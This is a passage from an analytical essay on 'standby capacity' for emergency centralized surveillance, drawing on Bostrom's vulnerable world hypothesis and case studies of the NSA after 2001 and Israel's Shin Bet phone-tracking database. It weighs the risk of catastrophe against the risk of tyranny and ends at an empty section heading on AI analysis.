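# Standby capacity for emergency centralization and the danger of its misuse

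## What is standby capacity for emergency centralization?

Standby capacity for emergency centralization is a set of surveillance, legal and enforcement tools that a society builds in advance and leaves wholly or largely unused until an acute danger arises. Its proponents worry about a technology that makes destruction far easier than defense. They argue that a society facing such a technology might survive only through emergency centralization, a rapid transfer of monitoring and enforcement power to one authority.

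Suppose someone publishes instructions for a weapon that can destroy a city, and anyone can follow them with parts from a hardware shop. A state that already had a monitoring system might find and stop the people building the weapon within hours, but a state without one would have to design it, pay for it and debate it in parliament while the attacks went on. The same cameras would also show who comes to an opposition meeting, and the same response teams could arrest everyone there. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on the political effects of very fast technological change, lists surveillance among the developments that could let whoever holds power fix their values in place for good, but adds that better surveillance could also help catch bioterrorists and people plotting a coup.

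The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), quotes an example from a writer named Sanchez in which a state puts compulsory cameras in people's homes and officials may switch them on only with a warrant. The cameras, the warrant law and the officers who respond make up the standby capacity. Activation is the step that puts this capacity to full use, in this case by switching on every camera at once. The holders are the people or bodies able to take that step, with or without legal authority, so a technician with the master password is a holder even if the law gives technicians no such role. Misuse is activating or using the capacity for any purpose other than responding to the emergency it was built for.

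Capture means that control passes to people it was not meant for, whether by election, coup, infiltration or hacking. Elections count because the builders trust a certain kind of government, and voters can lawfully replace it with another kind. Misuse can also happen without capture, as when a minister in lawful office uses the cameras to spy on journalists, and someone who has captured the system may leave it unused for years.

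### Offense dominance and two ways of staying safe

Scholars of international relations have long written about an "offense-defense balance", which *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) defines as the "relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks". Others compare how much money each side must invest to win, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) does for computer security. People also use the phrase for the amount of damage an attack does, or for how vulnerable a state is to coercion. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that a single definition is probably not feasible.

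Offense dominance here means that attacking is so much easier or cheaper than defending that ordinary defenses cannot keep a society safe. A tilt in that balance toward offense is not enough. For example, burglars have some advantage over door locks, but most homes still don't get burgled.

In a society with centralized security, one authority does the monitoring and enforcing. Under pluralistic security, many independent actors defend themselves and check one another, and nobody is in overall control. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain network, argues for pluralism. His term "d/acc" means speeding up technologies that protect people without handing more power to a central authority. He imagines a pandemic threat in 2042. People own pocket testers that detect the new virus in a breath, buildings filter their air, and anyone with ordinary medical equipment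 can make a vaccine from open instructions. About 60 percent of people follow basic advice on masks and staying home, and the outbreak dies out without anyone directing the overall response.

Buterin also explains why this arrangement is fragile. He argues that decentralized and democratic societies do well when defense is easy. When defense is hard, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule of the strongest. Offense dominance therefore threatens pluralism both through the catastrophe itself and through a protector who takes power and never gives it up. He proposes building better defenses so that nobody needs such a protector.

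That remedy depends on good defenses being possible. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* assumes that for some weapons they are not, because defense is either hopeless or absurdly expensive. The only realistic control is then to limit the spread of the weapons beforehand. If a society lets them spread first, later enforcement has to be more invasive and also works less well. I think the two camps disagree mostly about whether good defenses against future weapons will be possible, and much less about the value of liberty.

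### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom makes the best-known argument that such weapons may exist. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which, luckily, are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one. He calls this scenario "easy nukes".

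Bostrom then considers how a government could respond, and each response fails. Secrecy fails because other physicists will have the same idea. A ban on nuclear physics fails because thousands of expelled students and professors will wonder about the reason for it, and some will guess right. Seizing the materials fails because glass and metal are everywhere. In the scenario he calls optimistic, many cities are lost and the survivors live without glass or electricity, subject to informers, police raids and constant digital monitoring. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

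Nothing about physics guaranteed that bombs would be hard to make. Bostrom draws the vulnerable world hypothesis from this: if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his term for the present order, in which states cannot reliably stop every individual, no body can reliably settle the gravest disputes between states, and people's motives vary widely. He defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

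The variety of motives matters because it includes people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Punishment does not deter them, so a state has to stop them physically.

*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a critique of Bostrom's paper, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is surely true, but Bostrom's argument requires very few. Shrinking the group also reduces the risk less than one would expect. Nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require to bring down civilization, so a rough calculation can treat each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) as equally likely. There are about 3.9 tenfold steps between 1 and 8,000. Halving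 the group from 8,000 to 4,000 removes 0.3 of a step, which lowers the risk by about 8 percent. Bostrom estimates a reduction of 5 to 10 percent.

The objection is stronger if it is about competence, because the danger comes from people who both want mass destruction and are able to cause it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so some organized groups do have the motive. Their failure to devastate civilization shows how much protection still comes from the difficulty of the task.

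Two of Bostrom's types of vulnerability matter for standby capacity. A Type-1 vulnerability exists when some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably use it to cause devastation. The more destructive the technology is, the harder it can be to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, the case might not qualify, because most cities would probably escape. It would qualify if they could instead spend that year making a germ that kills billions from a single release.

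A Type-2a vulnerability involves states or other powerful actors that can already devastate civilization and have strong reasons to do so. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, each superpower could expect the other's missile submarines to survive an attack and retaliate, which discouraged either from attacking first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first might have come through nearly unharmed. Each side would have known that the other had this option, and fear alone could have led even leaders who weren't fanatics to start a war.

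Each type of danger requires a capacity that the world lacks. Bostrom calls for preventive policing against Type-1 dangers that can stop any individual or small group from carrying out a gravely illegal act, with extremely high reliability. He also calls for global governance against Type-2a dangers, able to hold states to an agreement even when it conflicts with their vital interests. Neither capacity can replace the other. Domestic surveillance does little to prevent a first strike, and Bostrom allows that it could make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments with tight control over their own populations.

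He suggests a system in "standby mode" mainly for the Type-1 case. An international counterpart would need a body able to compel states, and he notes that, as far as his hypothesis goes, a single dominant superpower could fill that role in a dire enough emergency. He does not say whether anyone should build either capacity, all things considered.

### What standby capacity is not

Under permanent centralization, one authority watches and enforces whether or not there is an emergency. The "freedom tag" that Bostrom imagines around every neck, streaming video and sound around the clock, would be permanent centralization. The same tags would be standby capacity if they were kept in a warehouse under a law specifying when to hand them out. Since the equipment is identical, the difference lies entirely in how its holders use it, and that difference would disappear if nobody ever declared the emergency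 over. A capacity therefore remains "standby" only as long as someone can deactivate it after an emergency and does so.

A contingency plan is much less than a standby capacity. Officials can use a plan to look up whom to call, but they need a working surveillance system to intercept anyone, and Bostrom argues that such a system takes years to build while the warning might last only days. A plan is also far safer to keep, because a usurper would gain little from it. Emergency statutes fall between the two. They provide the legal part of a standby capacity, but not the sensors and staff it also needs.

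Ordinary police forces and armies also differ from a standby capacity in that they work every day and rely heavily on deterrence and on catching people afterward. Nobody expects them to stop everyone in advance, and murder continues even in well-run states. A state can tolerate that failure rate for murder, but it would be ruinous for a weapon that destroys a city, so preventive policing in Bostrom's sense would have to monitor far more than any police force does now. An army can already be turned against its own country, and many have been. A standby capacity would extend that danger because it could watch people inside their homes throughout a city, which soldiers occupying a capital cannot do.

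### Two ways to be wrong

A society deciding about standby capacity can err in two ways. It can be unprepared and lose cities or worse because it could not find the attackers in time. Or it can build the capacity and end up ruled by it. The second error involves what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism", an existing apparatus of total control that someone need only decide to start.

Either error could be permanent, whether it ends in a civilization destroyed by an attack or in tyranny. Tyrannies have usually fallen in the end, often with help from rivals abroad or rebels at home. But a regime that could see every conspiracy as it formed would have little to fear from rebels, and Bostrom warns that a world government captured by a bad enough ideology would have no rivals either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as open problems how to reach a world with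 no significant yearly risk of human extinction and how to avoid authoritarianism or a lasting lock-in of one order.

Features that reduce the risk of one error tend to increase the risk of the other. Wide coverage and fast activation, for example, make a system more useful against a bomb maker but also more useful to a dictator. A badly designed system, however, could miss the attack and still be used to oppress the public. Buterin adds that the risk often comes from the center itself, citing the possibility that the Covid pandemic began with government-funded research.

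How much weight each error deserves depends on whether offense will dominate, which nobody yet knows. The evidence is mixed and mostly indirect. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reports that a 2019 study by Garfinkel and Dafoe found that extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when spending is low, but that the advantage shifts as spending grows. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that the same study found wide variation between military technologies, with missiles probably favoring the attacker. There seems to be no general law about which side benefits.

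Biology looks like the most worrying field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. One study is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The report also treats how to steer the balance between offense and defense as an open question.

*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* grants that states which invent a powerful offensive weapon should expect rivals to copy it, and so have good reason to look for a defense. This seems right for states, and it is a reasonable argument for expecting the balance between offense and defense to stay stable. It is less reassuring about Type-1 dangers, because a person who does not plan to survive an attack has no reason to develop a defense against it.

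More research may reduce the uncertainty without ending it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that the hypothesis can't be tested in the usual way because it concerns all possible future technologies. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that capabilities that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He suspects that people choose between the two largely on intuitions from their own field. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous harm but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, at vast expense. He judges that in 2026 smaller actors could plausibly use bioengineering to cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost.

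Bostrom says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also thinks the hypothesis gives a reason to build up surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly in proportion to the hypothesis's probability. No one has a good way to quantify that probability.

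## Why build it before the danger appears?

Near the end of his paper, Bostrom argues that if a government waits to build intrusive surveillance until a particular danger comes into view, the danger may arrive faster than anyone can build the system. The argument for waiting is that nobody can say how likely such a weapon is, and if no danger ever appeared, citizens would never have run the risk of misuse.

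### Building time and warning time

Bostrom begins with the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could annihilate them. Scrapping most of the weapons would have cut the risk and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He doubts that a worse danger would reliably bring faster agreement. Governments need time to explain a treaty, bargain over it and set up the bodies that enforce it, and one reluctant country can delay the rest for decades.

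A single state has fewer parties to persuade, but it still has to build the system. Bostrom thinks something like his freedom tags would take many years to build and make reliable, not counting the time needed to win political support. The state might have hours or days of warning. In his example, a leading biology laboratory publishes a paper, and a week later a blogger explains how anybody could use the result for mass destruction. A state that started building then would finish years too late, so the system has to exist already. The state doesn't need to use it fully, or nearly fully, until the danger appears.

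Whether a state should build the system early depends on how much warning it will get compared with the time it needs to build and activate the system. Let B be the time needed to build a reliable system, A the time needed to activate a finished one, and W the time from when the danger is plain until ruin. If W is longer than B + A, the state can safely wait to build. If W is longer than A but shorter than B + A, waiting fails but a standby capacity works. If W is shorter than A, standby fails as well, and only a system already in full use could catch the attacker. Suppose building takes eight years and activation takes two days. The state can then wait if it will get 15 years of warning, but it needs a standby capacity if it will get two weeks. With 12 hours of warning, neither waiting nor standby works.

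Bostrom's worst case, a warning of a few hours, is close to that last situation. Freedom tags stored in a warehouse would be useless, because nobody could hand out millions of them in an afternoon. The cameras would already have to be installed, powered and networked, and the officers would need to have practiced on real people. So the shorter the expected warning, the closer a useful standby capacity comes to permanent surveillance.

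Some dangers develop slowly enough that governments can wait for them to appear before building the capacity to respond. Twelve years passed between Szilard's idea and the first atomic bomb, and making the material for a bomb still requires large plants that inspectors can find. Governments didn't found the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects such plants, until 1957, but the world survived the delay because so few states could build a bomb. Greenhouse gas emissions also leave time to respond, because they build up slowly and a state can punish polluters afterward. Some biological techniques may leave less time. Bostrom thinks a dangerous technique might at first work only for experts in a particular type of laboratory, and that several years could pass before an average person could master it. Screening laboratory staff would help during those years if someone recognized the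 danger at the start.

The hard cases are weapon recipes that spread at once and need only common materials. Even then, the first attack serves as a warning to the survivors if it destroys only one city, terrible as that would be, but not if it releases a germ that kills billions.

A state could also try to get earlier warning. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as a nearly random process. He proposes mapping possible technologies and their connections so that researchers can find the dangerous ones before anyone invents them. He argues that this doesn't require knowing every technical detail. The map would help more with dangers that follow from known science than with surprises, and publishing a map of the worst weapons would also help attackers.

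### The NSA after September 2001

A state can act quickly in an emergency when it already has much of what it needs. On October 4, 2001, 23 days after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, to collect communications without court warrants. The order covered the content of some international calls and emails, and bulk records of who had contacted whom, including records of Americans' domestic calls. Bush's order mainly gave the NSA permission. The agency could begin within days because it already had the analysts and computers, and telephone companies already carried the traffic and kept the records.

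This fits Bostrom's claim that activation can be much quicker than construction, but it also shows that legal obstacles can make activation take weeks, which would be too slow for his worst case. Quick activation did not guarantee results either. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Bulk collection continued until November 2015.

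### The Shin Bet's phone database

Israel's case is a closer test because the government used an existing system for an emergency it wasn't built for. On March 15, 2020, the cabinet approved emergency regulations that let the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, track COVID-19 patients and the people around them, according to Al-Monitor's *Coronavirus crisis exposes Shin Bet's secret database* (2020). The Shin Bet used a database it had been running for 18 years. Brookings' *How Israel's COVID-19 mass surveillance operation works*, by Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler and Rachel Aridor Hershkowitz of the Israel Democracy Institute, describes the database, which was called "the Tool" and which few senior politicians knew existed.

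The Tool takes data from phone companies on everyone in Israel who uses their services. The data include each phone's location, browsing history, and a record of every call and text, but not the content of messages. For contact tracing, the Health Ministry gave the Shin Bet a patient's name, identity number and phone number. The agency then looked for everyone who had spent at least 15 minutes within two meters of the patient during the previous two weeks, and the ministry texted those people an order to quarantine.

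Meanwhile the ministry developed a voluntary tracing app, Hamagen. It needed about 4.5 million users to be truly effective, but about 1.5 million people installed it and a third of them later removed it. The old system had reached nearly everyone at once, which supports the argument for building capacity before it is needed.

A standby capacity may be ready in time but unsuited to the emergency that comes. After a week, the ministry reported that the Tool had found two-thirds of the known sources of infection, and ordinary investigations only a third. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkowitz reply that nobody had compared the Tool with other digital methods. Arab News reports that in October 2020 Israel's state comptroller found ordinary contact tracing significantly more effective. It also reports an estimate that the Tool had wrongly sent at least 100,000 people into quarantine.

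The courts reacted quickly, but narrowing the program took a year. The Supreme Court issued an interim injunction on March 19, 2020, one day after the rights group Adalah filed a petition, according to the group's *In milestone decision, Supreme Court rules Israel can't legally use Shin Bet*. On April 26 the court ordered the tracking to stop unless parliament began to legislate within days, as Altman (2020) reported in *High Court says gov't must legislate COVID-19 phone-tracking*. The tracking ended in June. In July, as infections rose again, parliament authorized it for three weeks and then kept extending it, Courthouse News reports. The Shin Bet's director, Nadav Argaman, had pleaded with the cabinet not to make his agency resume.

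On March 1, 2021, the judges said they feared that a temporary measure was slowly becoming permanent. They gave the government until March 14 to limit the tracking to confirmed carriers who refused to answer investigators' questions (Lincoln Daily News, 2021). They left the law in force (Verfassungsblog, 2021).

Two months later the Shin Bet used the same tracking technology during clashes between Palestinian protesters and police at the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, according to The Times of Israel's *Attorney general defends use of surveillance tech against Palestinian protesters*. It texted hundreds of Palestinians, telling them it had identified them as taking part in violence and that they would "be held accountable". The Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) recounts what followed in *Threatening Messages from the Shin Bet to Arab Citizens and Residents* (2024). The agency admitted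 mistakes in the wording and scope of the messages but defended the practice. ACRI and Adalah petitioned the Supreme Court in August 2022, arguing that the agency had selected recipients by national identity as well as location. State lawyers cited the agency's power to investigate and prevent threats, and promised that it had learned lessons. The court dismissed the petition on April 2, 2024.

The Shin Bet had always had the Tool for security work, and the 2021 ruling restricted only its use against COVID-19, so protest surveillance did not grow out of the pandemic program. The case shows only that judges can restrain an emergency use of a system while its holders keep the system and their older powers over it.

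The holders' superiors can also put pressure on them. In April 2025 Ronen Bar, then head of the Shin Bet, swore in an affidavit that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had asked him to use the agency's resources to monitor antigovernment protesters, according to The Irish Times' *Affidavit from Shin Bet chief alleges Binyamin Netanyahu requested illegal actions* (2025). Netanyahu's office called the affidavit lies, Bendel reported in *PM wanted me to obey him, not court*. Bar's allegation was about the agency's resources in general and did not mention the phone database. The agency's work has kept expanding since. In July 2026 ministers voted to redirect nearly 500 million shekels from a development plan for Arab communities to new Shin Bet and police units against organized crime, Kadri-Ovadia (2026) reported in *Government expands Shin Bet role in fight against Arab organized crime*.

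### A calm project against a panicked one

Bostrom's second argument for building early is that it could lower the risk of tyranny. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, fear would create strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A government that built a surveillance system in that mood would probably not spend long on safeguards. If a more careful government had already built a safer system in a time of calm, that project might never start.

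Building the system calmly in advance lowers the total risk only if it makes a later, panicked project sufficiently less likely. To use invented numbers, if there is a 20 percent chance that a later government builds a system in panic, and a 30 percent chance that such a system ends in tyranny, the risk of tyranny is 6 percent. A calm project that carries a 4 percent risk of tyranny would be an improvement if it ruled out the panicked one. If it only halved the chance of a panicked one, the total risk would rise to about 7 percent.

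So building early makes sense only if a panicked project is likely otherwise, and if the calm one is much safer and stays that way under later governments. People in a crisis must also be willing to use it with its safeguards intact, and the NSA case suggests they may not be. In 1978, after investigations into earlier abuses, Congress passed a law requiring a special court to approve wiretaps for foreign intelligence. Those safeguards were designed in relative calm, but Bush secretly bypassed them in 2001. Israel's cabinet did reuse an existing system instead of building a new one, which gives Bostrom some support, but it bypassed parliament to do so.

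Building the system early is also politically difficult. Bostrom admits that the will to take strong preventive action may never appear without spectacular evidence of danger. Calm years are the best time to design safeguards, but they are also when it is hardest to win votes for the system. A government that still wants the system will be tempted to justify it as a tool against ordinary crime, and would then have a reason to use it every day. Bostrom's case doesn't rest entirely on this argument, however. He thinks even a net increase in the risk of tyranny might be worth accepting for protection against Type-1 dangers.

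### Do phones and cameras already amount to a standby capacity?

Standby capacity might emerge without anyone deciding to build it. Bostrom considers it possible that societies will drift toward near-total surveillance because each step is convenient, until one more step would make it total. He calculates that if monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 percent of world output. Analysis used to be a large obstacle because no state could employ enough officers to watch all the footage, but AI systems now transcribe speech and interpret video cheaply.

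Judging by the Tool, part of a standby capacity already exists wherever phone companies keep such records and a state can demand them. The records work well for tracing where known people went and who was with them. They help little with stopping a Type-1 attack, which requires recognizing an unknown person's preparations in a private room and getting officers there in time. When plotters are rare, false alarms can also far outnumber them. In a country of 10 million people with ten plotters, a detector that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag about 10,000 innocent people.

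A ruler who wants to intimidate a crowd needs much less than Bostrom's emergency requires. A list of the phones near a mosque or a square is enough, and he may not mind a few hundred wrong names. Existing systems are therefore closer to what misuse requires than to what the emergency requires. A deliberate project would have to add the missing coverage and response teams, and it could also add better controls. Doing nothing leaves the present risk of misuse in place and provides little protection against the emergency.

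### Is the danger growing?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the urgency is real. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with bombs, germs or hacking, though many people in technology believe it. He cites Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Sandberg's index of how deadly weapons are climbed steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally deadly per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

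A flat record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because in Bostrom's easy nukes scenario the record would also have stayed flat until the week the recipe spread. The record still affects how soon a society should pay for protection, and a steady rise would have been a much better reason to hurry. Nielsen's view of small actors and bioengineering may describe the start of such a rise, but it is a judgment rather than a measurement.

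Hanson also cites the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law". He argues that extreme, unlikely scenarios can favor more government or less, and he sees no good way to weigh one set against the other. This is a fair criticism of the argument from timing taken alone, because a short warning and permanent tyranny are both extreme scenarios. Bostrom says that his paper leaves out most of the case against surveillance. Hanson replies that the search for new possibilities should cover the neglected downsides of governance as thoroughly as the upsides, and he would prioritize improving the quality of governance in general.

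### Faster progress as an alternative

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues for speeding technology up instead. He assumes that every dangerous invention has an antidote, as a germ has a vaccine, and that safety depends on which arrives first. If ten inventions, including a weapon and its antidote, arrive one at a time in random order, the antidote has a 50 percent chance of coming before the weapon. If they arrive in batches of five, there is a 4 in 9 chance that both come in the same batch, and the chance that the antidote arrives no later than the weapon rises to about 72 percent. Tabarrok adds that faster progress also shortens any period in which the weapon exists without its antidote.

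Tabarrok's argument is weakest on the step from inventing an antidote to using it, because an antidote may have to reach billions of people, while a weapon may need only one user in one place. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, but Americans outside trials didn't receive their first doses until December. Tabarrok can define an antidote as something cheap and powerful enough to work in time, but then it is much harder to believe that every weapon has one. A standby capacity could cover the months between inventing an antidote and distributing it, so the two approaches are partly compatible.

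His other argument is that a global surveillance state meant to prevent catastrophe would itself be one. States have carried out many of history's worst massacres, and he notes that the Khmer Rouge executed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population. A global surveillance state would have to crush dissent to keep power. It would have reason to freeze technology that might threaten its position, while developing the most dangerous weapons for its own use. He also sees no reason to expect that a state able to prevent disasters would do so, since existing states subsidize fossil fuels and farming despite the harm.

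Most of this criticism is aimed at a permanent world government, which goes much further than a national system on standby, and Bostrom never endorsed either one all things considered. But the point about incentives still applies, because having the power to stop an attack doesn't give a government the will to do it. Ćirković adds that oppression may itself create people who want to destroy civilization. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after the Cultural Revolution ruins her life. A novel is thin evidence, but if the effect is real, the rough calculation in which halving the apocalyptic residual cuts the risk by about 8 percent implies that doubling it would add about the same amount.

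### Would narrow measures be enough?

A society could also guard the places where trouble seems likely. Bostrom lists many such measures and suggests starting with them. States could leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies that check their customers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA. They could run background checks on staff in certain laboratories, track key materials, and pay for outbreak monitoring and better air filters. These measures also slow attackers down, which gives society more warning. They are much safer to have in place, too, because a record of DNA orders would do little to help a dictator suppress a protest.

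Bostrom argues that controls on materials and better defenses protect against only some scenarios, and perhaps only for a time. Controls on materials worked for uranium, but they would fail if nuclear weapons could be made from common materials. Better defenses may fail too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. This is a reason to doubt that air filters and vaccines would be enough, but it is a weaker objection to screening DNA orders, which is meant to keep the weapons from being made.

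The case for a general standby capacity therefore rests on dangers that nobody can yet identify, since narrower measures can often cover known ones. Unknown dangers are also hard to detect through surveillance. Cameras and software can find bomb makers only once someone has specified what bomb making looks like, and if the steps resemble ordinary cooking or repair work, even full coverage will not tell them apart from it. Bostrom accepts that feasibility depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are and whether officers can distinguish them from innocent behavior. A standby capacity built years in advance could still lack a description of what to look for when it was needed.

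## What would it consist of, and who would hold it?

A standby capacity has five parts: sensors, stored data, analysis, legal authority to act, and forces able to intervene. Knowing exactly what bomb making looks like, for example, is useless without cameras to spot it and officers to stop it. Each part can be more or less dormant. Nobody has built the whole system, so activation times are rough guesses based on how long comparable steps took. Bush's order to the NSA, for example, came 23 days after the September 11 attacks.

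| Part | Deeply dormant | Lightly dormant | Rough time to full use (deep; light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Tags or cameras in a warehouse | Cameras installed and networked but switched off | Months; minutes |
| Stored data | No records | Records on everyone, sealed until an emergency | Too late to recover the past; hours |
| Analysis | Software that has run only on test data | Software in daily use on a narrow task | Weeks or months; hours |
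| Legal authority | A draft bill | A law in force that needs only a declaration | Weeks; hours |
| Forces | Reservists with other jobs | Trained units on call | Days; minutes |

The government needs legal authority before it can use the other parts, which can then start up at the same time. Activation therefore takes as long as the legal step plus the slowest of the other parts. If a cabinet can declare an emergency in six hours and the police are ready an hour later, but handing out tags takes two months, activation takes about two months. Depending on the danger, sensors can also be phone masts or monitors on AI chips. Those already running for another purpose are the quickest to use.

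Stored data are the hardest part to keep dormant, because unless the state records everyone in advance, it enters the emergency with no history to search. Sealing the records doesn't fully solve this problem. *New Data Security Requirements and the Proceduralization of Mass Surveillance Law* (2025) argues that collecting metadata (records of who contacted whom, and when) about virtually everyone is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence, even with procedural safeguards. Deleting old records limits the harm but also how far back investigators can look. Germany's system for screening air passengers automatically deleted about 467 million records in 2024 when they reached a six-month limit, according to Heise's *BKA*.

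A dormant law needs almost no upkeep, but requiring a parliamentary vote before it can be used adds hours or days. Pre-delegation is faster. A chapter of *Understanding Cyber Conflict* describes it as authorizing military action in advance, without knowing exactly when or how officials will use the permission. It saves time by giving more people the authority to act. Bostrom cites a claim by the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg that, for a significant part of the Cold War, the authority to launch American nuclear weapons extended several levels down the chain of command. Even more officers were physically able to launch them but lacked the authority to do so.

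### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom's most detailed picture of such a system in full use is the "High-tech Panopticon", named after an eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch any cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a name he chose for its Orwellian sound. The tag has microphones and cameras pointing in several directions. Encrypting a message gives no protection, because the tag films the screen. AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby, and if something looks suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex staffed day and night. A "freedom officer" there can speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

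The design includes safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them, and both software and people monitor the officers. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymized version of suspicious footage, and the authorities receive the original only if at least ten of the citizens think it deserves investigation. In a milder version, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. This would help only if the state already knew whom to list.

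Bostrom's assumed cost of $140 per person a year, under 1 percent of world GDP, comes to about $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people. He doesn't show how to reach $140, and wages for human reviewers could take up much of it. If officers spent five minutes a week on each wearer, the stations would need about 19 million full-time staff, who would take half the budget at $30,000 each. At five minutes a year per wearer, about 370,000 officers would be enough. The cost therefore depends heavily on how much of the monitoring can be automated.

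Software is getting cheaper quickly. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labor that large-scale surveillance requires. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimates that AI could process the feeds of all 100 million CCTV cameras in the United States for about $30 billion a year, assuming one frame every ten seconds at a hundredth of a cent per frame. That is about $315 per camera, more than twice Bostrom's figure per person, and analyzing one frame every ten seconds can miss a lot. But Dwarkesh expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold each year, so after two years the same money would pay for ten frames a second.

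Bostrom thinks the system could even save money, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. But a state would get those savings only by using the system every day. If the state kept it on standby, it would pay for the equipment without reducing crime, so a state that built the system to save money would have a reason not to leave it dormant.

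### The detection arithmetic

Suppose one in a million of the world's 8 billion people belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the would-be destroyers. A detector that monitors everyone, catches 99 percent of these 8,000 people, and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 7,920 would-be destroyers and about 8 million innocent people. Bostrom expected a terrified public to accept a hundred innocent prisoners for every plotter, but this detector would flag about a thousand. It would also miss 80 would-be destroyers. The loss would be terrible if each of them could destroy a city, and if they could release a germ that kills billions, a single one of them could cause a global catastrophe.

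Adjusting the detector doesn't solve this. In *Data Mining for Terrorists*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2006) explains that a more sensitive system misses fewer plots but raises more false alarms, and a less sensitive one does the reverse. He contrasts terrorism with credit card fraud, where a false alarm leads only to a short phone call to the cardholder. Because terrorist plots are very rare and have no well-defined profile, he expects false alarms to overwhelm even very accurate systems.

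The 0.1 percent figure is also optimistic, because a freedom tag would judge its wearer repeatedly. At one judgment a minute, the software would make about 526,000 a year. To keep the yearly chance of a false flag at 0.1 percent, it could make only about one error in 500 million judgments. Schneier's *We're Giving Up Privacy and Getting Little in Return* does a similar calculation for events instead of people, and finds that the police would have to investigate 27 million possible plots every day.

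The enforcement arm would have to check these flags quickly. If checking each person took two officers one day, 8 million flags would require 16 million officer-days, which about 73,000 officers could complete in a year. But the flags would all arrive on the day of activation, and clearing them in two days would take 8 million officers. A state without that many officers would have to decide whom to leave alone, or detain people first and investigate later.

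Some checks are easy to settle. London's police use live facial recognition, which compares passing faces with a list of wanted people. Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts in a year. Officers didn't stop four of those people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Checking a suspected weapon can be more dangerous. In October 2025 an AI system at a Maryland high school mistook a student's bag of Doritos for a gun. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* (2025) recounts that safety officials quickly realized the mistake, but administrators miscommunicated. Police handcuffed and searched the student, who told The Banner that they had pointed their guns at him. Officers who expected to meet someone with a city-destroying bomb would probably be at least as frightened.

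### What AI analysis could change

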